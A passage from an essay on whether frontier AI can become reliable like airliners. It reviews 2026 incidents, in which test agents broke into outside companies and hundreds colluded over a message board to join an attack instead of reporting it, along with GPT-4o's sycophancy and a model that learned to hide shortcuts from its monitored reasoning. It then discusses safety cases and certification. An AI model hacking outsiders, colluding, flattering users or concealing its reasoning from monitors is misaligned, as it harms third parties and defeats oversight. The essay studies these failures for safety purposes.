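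AISI's main mistake was to keep relying on its judgement, made with earlier, weaker models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough. OpenAI announced on 21 July that models in a hacking test had attacked another company, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. Yet the actions that AISI later catalogued took place between 25 and 28 July, when its models still had open internet access and it had no system designed to watch the runs as they happened.

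Four days is a short time for a public body to change a standard procedure. AISI also could not have learned from OpenAI that agents might cooperate, because OpenAI first revealed the message board on 5 August, by which time one of AISI's own agents had left public messages offering to work with others. So the cooperation may have surprised AISI, but an attack on outsiders should not have.

The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising given how AISI had set up the test. He was writing after the event, but AISI's own list of causes largely supports his view. The task was hard, a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to complete by permitted means, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. This was a failure of foresight, although AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the first alarm. AISI (2026) has since concluded that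 a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the new version had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the version based on the test and trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

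The trial could hardly have detected the fault, because people often like being flattered. But OpenAI could have recognised that earlier research was relevant. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on their preferences can make a model more sycophantic. The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI had a specific reason to check for sycophancy.

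The episode was a failure of foresight, though it could also be seen as a normal accident. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem in combination, which resembles Perrow's account of small faults. But testers had noticed the combined result before release, even if they could not explain it. OpenAI had their vague warning and clearly favorable measurements, and it discounted the warning.

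### Google's misplaced penalty

The last case harmed nobody outside the company. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, which might have looked like success on its own.

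Researchers at OpenAI had reported the same effect in March 2025. When they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. Other developers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had given its grading software access to Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes.

Google understood the danger and gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise written reasoning. It wrongly assumed that the penalty applied only where its engineers intended. They may not have expected this ordinary mistake, since programmers rarely expect their own errors, but anyone who knew the earlier research could have predicted its effect. Google deserves some credit for measuring and publishing that effect.

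### The verdicts together

| Case | Assumption that failed | Prior warning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents would stay inside the test environment and would not join forces. | OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May and June, and found a server compromised on 5 July. | Failure of foresight, and possibly negligence in resuming the tests. The cooperation was probably unforeseeable before May. |
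| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | The test machines were offline. | Milder recklessness in earlier models. Nobody had checked the connection. | Probably negligence over the connection. The models' behaviour was partly foreseeable. |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open internet access was still an acceptable risk. | OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Failure of foresight |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good scores and happy users meant good behaviour. | Testers' doubts, and research from 2023 | Failure of foresight |
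| Google, October 2026 (date of disclosure) | The penalty did not affect written reasoning. | Research from March 2025 | Ordinary mistake with a foreseeable effect |

The five cases in the table are far too few to show that epistemic accidents hardly ever happen in AI. If they were a random sample of failures, and a fraction p of all failures were epistemic accidents, the chance of finding none among the five would be (1 − p)⁵, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 45%. So even a random sample of this size would be compatible with epistemic accidents making up two-fifths of all failures.

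The sample is also far from random. Three of the five cases involve hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and those three came to light within about two weeks of one another. All five come from organisations that chose to publish and decided how much to reveal. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another six in September, along with a framework for future disclosures. Nobody outside the companies knows how many failures they have found and not described, or how many uneventful tests produced warnings like those OpenAI missed.

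Companies' searches may also miss unforeseeable failures, because a company can search only for failures it knows how to describe. After its first search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs that a model had reached the internet, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. That result is reassuring about unauthorised internet access, but an epistemic accident may leave traces that nobody has thought to look for.

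## Can AI become reliable in the way airliners did?

Airliners became extremely reliable even though nobody can prove a new one safe by testing it. The aviation industry did this by changing its designs slowly and learning from decades of accidents. Developers of frontier models collect far more usage data than airlines ever have, and they can correct many mistakes faster. But because they release new models every few months, much of what they learn from one model may not hold for the next.

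### The aviation paradox

No test can last long enough to confirm the one-in-a-billion failure rate that aviation regulators demand, so engineers test the parts and calculate the rest. Even the tests require a good deal of judgement. To find out whether an engine can withstand a bird strike, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and engineers still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that nobody should be able to reach a figure like one in a billion from so many judgements.

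Yet the predictions have usually come true. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for more than 20 hours a day, so after some years anyone can count the failures. Downer cites a calculation from 1998 that someone who took a random flight every day would have to do so for 19,000 years before the chance of dying in a crash passed 50%. That is a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

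His explanation is that regulators rely less on the tests than their paperwork suggests. In practice, they look at how earlier airliners performed, check that the proposed changes will do no harm, and assume the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones.

A record like that is useful only if the new aircraft closely resembles the old. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for almost seventy years. Computerised flight controls and composite materials both promised to save weight, and therefore fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Air forces, whose aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, in effect tested the new technology for civil aviation. Downer may exaggerate how little changed. Many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical. He takes this as further proof of how conservative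 they are, but it could equally be evidence that the change really was radical.

Slow change also keeps the lessons from one aircraft useful for the next. Investigators have sometimes spent years searching the ocean floor for the wreckage of one aircraft, and Boeing collects what it learns from service in a volume that its designers consult when planning a new model. These lessons are often specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain arrangement of rivets in salty air, and would be of little use if the next aircraft were built without rivets.

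The aviation industry could learn from its accidents because it survived them. A crash can kill hundreds of people, but other aircraft keep flying and investigators usually have wreckage to examine. Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to be patient, since an airliner that merely seems unreliable can be a financial disaster for its maker.

*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) notes that other writers on the industry credit strict certification and redundancy instead. The two explanations overlap, because the industry writes some of its lessons into certification rules. But certification doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since Concorde had to pass it too.

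### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of any airliner flying today. It needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, and in July 2000 one crashed after taking off from Paris.

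Concorde had never crashed before that day, and many people still remember it as a safe aircraft. But by the 3/n rule, even 50,000 flights without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one in 17,000. If Concorde's true crash rate had been one in ten million flights, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 0.5%. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about its safety and should have refused to approve such an unfamiliar design.

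He thinks nuclear regulators are in a similar position with every reactor. The world had about 400 working power reactors in 2011. Even if they had all been identical, they would have had to run for about 860 years without an accident to accumulate the three billion hours needed under the 3/n rule. But some reactors are cooled with ordinary water and others with heavy water or gas, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to the local risk of earthquakes and floods.

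After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that the designs of those reactors had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant is no evidence about another, then years without an accident are no evidence either. He cites estimates that serious meltdowns have historically occurred once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one every three to nine years.

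Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and calculations, which aviation regulators only appear to do. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) concludes that understanding why airliners don't crash should make people doubt similar claims of reliability for other technologies. The argument is about how well anyone can know the risk, so a society might still reasonably prefer an uncertain risk from reactors to the known harm from burning coal. It would then have to prepare for meltdowns, but American evacuation plans assume small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the regulator's fallout models covered only 50 miles.

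### Which of aviation's advantages does AI share?

Frontier AI most clearly lacks a stable design. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI. One said that a manufacturer spends five years researching and testing a component, then leaves it alone unless something goes badly wrong. The same expert feared that new versions of AI software would arrive before anyone had time to assess how the last one performed in real life. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States currently allow AI only in systems that are not critical to safety, and they do not let it learn in flight.

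Most frontier models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, so a developer could reply that they are also refinements of a single design. But the same network can behave very differently after different training. Betley's team made GPT-4o malicious with 6,000 examples, without altering its architecture. Some experience does carry over, such as the knowledge that models cheat on tests, but estimates of how often a failure happens and how severe it is carry over badly, as AISI found when it relied on a judgement it had made with weaker models.

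Service experience is the condition that AI appears to meet best. If the public holds a billion conversations a day with a model for four months, the developer has a record of 120 billion uses, while a modern type of airliner makes at most about a billion flights. With no failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below one in 40 billion. But that figure assumes that someone noticed every failure. People notice airliner crashes, but they could easily miss a wrong dose of weedkiller in a model's answer. Most of the conversations would also be about ordinary matters, so they would reveal little about what the model does when someone gives it control of a company's servers.

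AI developers can undo many failures quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of ChatGPT within three days, while the FAA's rule on multiple cracks came ten years after the Aloha Airlines Flight 243 accident. Developers can also repeat a failure, as Anthropic did when it reran Mythos 5 from a point partway through its hacking incident. Accident investigators can almost never do this. They could not, for example, refly Flight 243 with better glue to test whether that would have prevented the accident.

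But a correction may cause new trouble. Another of Hayes and Skogstad's experts pointed out that each round of training can create hazards that earlier versions did not have. A patch on a fuselage doesn't change how the landing gear works, whereas training a model to give shorter answers might change its advice on chemicals. Retesting is cheap and can catch some of these side effects, provided testers know what to look for.

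Companies face mixed commercial pressure to make AI reliable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. After a transport accident, it is fairly easy to attribute the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media causes, so its makers have had less reason to be careful.

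Model developers also have rivals only a few months behind them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, says that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Aircraft makers compete fiercely too, but they could leave a risky innovation to the air forces for twenty years. An AI developer that waited even one year would probably lose its place at the frontier.

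### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect AI to become safe much as other technologies have. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades while people remained in control. They argue that AI methods may improve very fast, but that people adopt them slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

One example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals learn to be cautious from failures like this.

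They also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took over two decades because developers had to limit the harm from mistakes at each stage. If this pattern holds, AI will become reliable slowly, much as aviation did, one industry at a time.

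On this view, organisations will discover dangerous behaviour in AI systems early. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, the owner will shut it down, and its makers will redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. They treat deception by a model as an important but ordinary engineering problem.

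The hacking incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI and much less while developers are building it. But most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Hospitals' and banks' caution about adopting AI gave no protection, because the harm came before there was a product for them to adopt.

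Later events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. They argue that the main defences should lie outside the model. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, and AISI decided that its test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. An outside defence worked when the maintainer of the software project that Mythos 5 attacked refused the malicious code.

### Why advanced AI might be different

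*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist who now researches AI safety, describes a way to make something reliable without millions of flights. From 2015 to 2021 the physicist worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the instrument there, but it worked the first time.

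They could do this because they knew exactly what the instrument had to do and what heat, radiation and vibration it would face. They also had a theory that connected each component's tolerance to the performance of the whole. They designed their tests to produce many measurements, which they compared with the theory's predictions. A discrepancy could reveal something they had left out, even if the instrument had passed.

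The physicist doubts that anyone can yet do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a very capable person can. Suppose someone asks such a system to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. Much of the system's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of, so engineers could not write down the right behaviour in advance.

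An obvious reply is that they only need to specify what it must not do. A commenter on the essay notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed methods of this kind, in which engineers identify the outcomes they want to prevent and the system states in which those outcomes could occur. The physicist answers that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow their intent. This seems right for a general agent, but it is less convincing for a narrow product such as the gardening assistant, where a simple program can compare each dose with the label.

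Another commenter suggests first making models very reliable at narrow tasks. The physicist compares this to engineering a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A car that almost never fails on the track may fail constantly in the rain, and its makers could predict this only if they understood how tyres behave on wet roads. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that cars can move from the track to the rain in stages. They and the physicist disagree largely about whether AI will change so much in one step that experience from earlier stages gives no guidance.

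The physicist thinks it will, and doesn't think gradual progress will help. If a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the power and then one with a fifth is no use. This argument assumes that the smaller tests give no warning, but AI tests have sometimes given plenty. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Gradual progress helps when a failure first appears in a mild form and people act on it, but not when the failure appears only with more capability or opportunity, or when a model behaves well because it detects a test.

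Copies of a model share the same faults, which weakens one commenter's hope that large numbers of AI systems could be made safe because well-behaved copies could outnumber and police the bad ones. In July, about 700 agents joined the attack instead of reporting it.

### When a failure is too large to learn from

Aviation's method of learning from accidents cannot work if nobody can recover from the first serious failure. Suppose each new generation of models has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten generations without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. After ten safe generations, the record would look the same whether the risk had been 1% each time or zero. Ten successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 26% per generation.

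In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow weighed how catastrophic an accident with a technology could be against how much would be lost by doing without it. On that basis he advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting research on recombinant DNA, and tolerating airliners and chemical plants while trying to improve them. AI is hard to classify this way because the same model can write a poem or attack a power grid. A regulator could still apply his test to particular uses, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision. But the regulator would have to judge in advance how bad the worst accident could be, and that judgement might also rest on a false belief.

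In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Downer's work helps explain the early ignorance, since much of the missing knowledge comes only from using the technology. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies whose errors they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. His advice favours a model that runs on its developer's computers over one whose parameters anyone can download, and it gives a hospital a reason to keep staff who can work without AI.

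In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to forbidding a technology until someone has shown it to be safe, because such a rule prevents the trials through which people learn. The rule also has victims, although they are harder to identify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to absorb unexpected harm and recover from it, but he accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger with confidence.

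Resilience is a good answer to most epistemic accidents, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against a failure nobody has imagined. But enough people and institutions must survive to carry out the recovery. Wildavsky's approach therefore suits harms that begin small and stay correctable, while Perrow's suits those that might not. Collingridge's advice is useful to regulators who can't tell which kind they are facing, because it aims to keep errors correctable.

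Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies or governments, which they think would concentrate power and leave defenders without good tools. They admit that their preference for open models could make matters worse if AI does become uncontrollable, and they doubt that compromise between the two views will work. Their doubt seems too pessimistic about some measures. Stronger defences for power grids and hospitals would limit the damage from attacks by either criminals or runaway models, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such defences against both.

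### Would slowing down help?

If developers learn too slowly to keep up with their own models, they could release new ones less often. Amodei argued in September 2026 that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

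The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter on that post wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

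The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days as a rule for the industry, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland gives these median estimates of the delay if companies kept to the rule throughout AI's most rapid advance:

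| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but they are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

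Some critics think Amodei's approach is not cautious enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's belief that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

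A pretraining delay can be worthwhile even though it postpones dangerous capabilities only slightly, because the benefit depends on what Anthropic's staff do in the meantime. If they spend six weeks securing the company's servers before training starts, the next model will be better protected from its first day, even if rivals reach the same capabilities on almost the same date.

A law could slow every American developer at once, which would ease the competitive pressure that the companies' employees described. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of one, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a discussion draft of the act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre,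 require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs".

To limit capabilities, CAISI would have to rely on tests that can miss what matters. It could measure inputs such as computing power more easily, but better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and developers would release several generations of models in that time. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts much sooner.

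Time alone does not produce knowledge. BOAC's first grounding of its Comets lasted about ten weeks and did not prevent the second crash. The second grounding succeeded because it lasted until investigators had found the cause. At Aloha, 18 years of corrosion reports did not lead anyone to question the tear straps.

A slowdown is therefore more useful if developers say beforehand what they need to find out, and resume when they know it instead of on a fixed date. They would also learn more if people kept using the existing models in the meantime, because each design would have a longer record before its successor arrived. Six weeks may be long enough to secure a server, but explaining why a model misbehaves will probably take longer. OpenAI took ten weeks to work out what its own agents had been doing, and researchers were still arguing about the cause of emergent misalignment in November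 2026, more than a year and a half after its discovery.

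## What should approval of a frontier model rest on?

Approval of a frontier model should rest mainly on limits that keep the harm tolerable if the model fails, because they can work even when nobody has predicted the failure. Good test results, a disciplined development process and a well-argued safety case all make failure less likely, but a developer can have all three and still be wrong about its model. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem for decades.

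### What an aircraft certificate certifies

Before American airlines can fly a new type of airliner, the FAA has to certify that the design meets its safety regulations. Certification does not guarantee that the aircraft is safe. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) quotes an FAA manager who told a 1990 conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety".

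Part of the reason is that FAA staff do not know the machines well enough. For example, the FAA set the speed for bird-strike tests at 200 knots, arguing that a faster bird would put less stress on the fan blades, but the pilots' union doubted this. The people best able to settle such questions have worked on similar engines for years, usually for the manufacturer.

The FAA therefore appoints some of the manufacturer's engineers, whom the manufacturer still pays, to check the design on its behalf. The FAA had about three of these designees for each member of its certification staff in 1980, and 11 by 1992. Congress's auditors concluded in 1993 that the FAA was delegating 90% to 95% of its regulatory work to designees.

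The FAA delegated the most certification work on the newest technology. It handed over practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not understand the system well enough to say how to test it. It kept more of the work on aircraft structures, which had changed less. Downer's theory predicts the most epistemic accidents in new technology, which is where the FAA most needed its own view and was least able to form one.

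Downer concludes that the FAA assesses people because it can't fully assess aircraft. FAA staff learn which engineers are competent and honest, and whether respected engineers have doubts about a design. A British defence regulator interviewed in 1996 judged contractors the same way. The regulator said that some groups in an organisation were fit for safety-critical work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

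Critics objected that manufacturers were in effect certifying themselves. Official inquiries replied that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does, because crashes reduce their sales. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer found this reply credible but incomplete. A manufacturer's survival may depend on a new design, and engineers are rarely the most impartial judges of their own work.

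### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and Boeing's control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

By then the FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to select and manage the engineers who acted on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and some FAA staff who had reviewed the earlier version did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and correct it within seconds. It tested this assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB later found that the tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the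 FAA about MCAS.

Engineers have always known that sensors fail, so these were not epistemic accidents, but they show how delegated approval can break down. A regulator that relies on a company's engineers needs to hear their doubts, but the company can keep those doubts from the regulator. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the designees itself and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

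AI regulators would depend on developers at least as heavily. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) warns that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers that the companies choose. This is slightly overstated, since government bodies such as AISI also test some models. But the commercial pressure to be safe is probably weaker than in aviation, where the victims, in Perrow's words, are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed", whereas the harm to people who follow a chatbot's bad advice may be hard to see, randomly distributed and slow to appear.

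### Approval based on test results

The simplest rule would be to approve any model that passes a set of tests. Anyone can repeat the tests, and nobody has to judge the developer's character. But a model can pass every test and still have a fault that none of them could have exposed.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much a result supports a claim, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. One measure is the probability of the result if the system is sound, divided by its probability if the system has a particular fault. In the gardening case, the assistant gave wrong doses only after a customer had mentioned a pet. It would have passed the test of 3,000 isolated questions with or without that fault, so the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the fault is absent.

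A clean result on 1,000 replayed conversations is strong evidence against a common fault but weak evidence against a rare one. If a fault affects one conversation in 100, an assistant without it is about 23,000 times (1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) as likely to produce a clean result as an assistant with it. If the fault affects only one in 100,000, the assistant without it is about 1.01 times as likely to do so, and the result is almost worthless. A regulator should therefore ask which faults a test could have revealed, as well as whether the model passed.

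### Approval based on the development process

DO-178C, the main software standard in civil aviation, grades software by the worst consequence of its failure and requires more work for higher grades. At the highest grade, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers have to meet 71 objectives. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and people who did not write the code verify much of the work.

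They also have to show that each condition in a decision makes a difference. Suppose a program should push the nose down if the reported angle is steep and the flaps are up. Three tests are enough: a steep angle with the flaps up, a shallow angle with the flaps up, and a steep angle with the flaps down. The nose should go down only in the first. Software that relied on a broken sensor would pass all three, because they check how the program uses the reported angle, not whether that angle is correct.

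This approach makes careless mistakes rarer, and it has worked very well for conventional software. Downer quotes Rushby's 1993 remark that engineers who cannot measure how well they have done look instead at "how hard we tried". But engineers can misdirect a great deal of effort, as Boeing did in its fatigue tests.

A frontier model has no lines of code that implement a requirement such as "never recommend a dangerous dose", so nobody can trace that requirement through the model. A regulator could still require developers to record what data they used and to have an independent reviewer check the software that rewards and penalises a model in training. Such a check might have caught Google's misplaced penalty.

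### Approval based on a safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence is good enough, not just list the tests it ran. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, which states the conditions under which the argument holds.

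British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), regulators were meant to set goals and let the people who know the technology decide how to meet them. Fixed rules tend to fall behind in industries that change quickly, and this is also the main reason safety cases appeal for AI.

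The gardening company could write a small safety case for a new version of its assistant:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | The new version, in the company's own app, for products in its database of labels |
| Claim | If the assistant gets a dose wrong, the chance that the customer sees it is below 1 in 10,000. |
| Argument | A separate program reads every answer before the customer does. It compares the dose with the product's label and blocks any that is too high. The cause of the assistant's error therefore doesn't matter. |
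| Evidence | Testers fed the program 30,000 dangerous doses, and it blocked them all. Two employees checked the database against the printed labels. |
| Recorded doubt | All the test doses were numbers with units. The program might not recognise "fill the cap twice". |
| Response | Block any answer about a product if the program can't find a dose in it. The doubt stays open until testers have tried this on doses in other forms. |

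Suppose 20,000 replayed conversations have also produced no wrong doses, which puts the assistant's error rate below 150 per million. The company might multiply this by the program's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and claim that customers will see at most 15 wrong doses in a billion answers. This is valid only if the assistant and the program fail independently. But an oddly worded question might lead the assistant to get the dose wrong and also write it in a form the program can't read.

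The argument is much harder to make for a frontier model. In their illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to demonstrate this from experience. The developer in their example instead argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause one. By July 2026, developers could no longer argue this about hacking, because models had broken into real companies. Developers of more capable models have to argue that their safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

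### When a safety case is only paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case meant to find such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

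The Nimrod Review (2009) criticised safety cases more generally for being too long and obscure, and for sitting on shelves after contractors had written them. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assembling proof of safety. Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. They add that little robust evidence shows the method works, and that regulators adopted it largely because it seems sensible.

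Bloomfield and Rushby propose ways to bring more scepticism to safety cases. Reviewers should record each doubt, which they call a "defeater", next to the step of the argument it challenges. Before approval, the developer must refute the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay on file so that later reviewers can see which objections the developer has already considered. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe.

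These proposals would probably have helped with the Nimrod, where the hazards were on record but nobody had dealt with them. They would help less against a false belief that everyone shares. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a conclusion only when nobody can think of new information that would change it. A safety case for the 737's tear straps might have met that standard when the aircraft entered service, because nobody had imagined that a row of small cracks could make them ineffective.

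Recording assumptions still makes a later warning easier to recognise. If OpenAI had written down that its safety depended on agents being unable to communicate, the team that saw the agents' message board in May 2026 would have known which conclusion it undermined.

### Approval based on limits that hold if the model fails

A developer can also restrict what a model can reach or do, so that a failure causes only tolerable harm. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the protection system in a nuclear power station, which monitors a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and acts when one leaves the safe range, without identifying the fault in the core.

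Limits that make a harm physically impossible are a stronger basis for approval than any estimate of probability. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. A model on a computer with no outside connection can't break into another company over the internet, however badly its training has gone.

Downer describes critics who complained that the FAA defined a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, and so paid too little attention to helping people survive a crash. About 80% of American airline accidents are survivable, and by some estimates fire, smoke or fumes caused three-quarters of the deaths in them. Some of those passengers might have lived if airlines had provided smoke hoods. An AI regulator that considers only whether a model will fail could likewise pay too little attention to limiting the harm if it does.

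Limits on a model also rest on assumptions, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when models they thought were contained reached the internet. But these assumptions are much easier to check than beliefs about what a model will do.

The other difficulty is that a limit can make a model less useful, and the right limit depends on the use. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft, because the dangers depend on what the software controls. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess. Its developer can limit who has access to it and what tools it comes with, but a hospital that lets it recommend treatments needs separate approval for that use.

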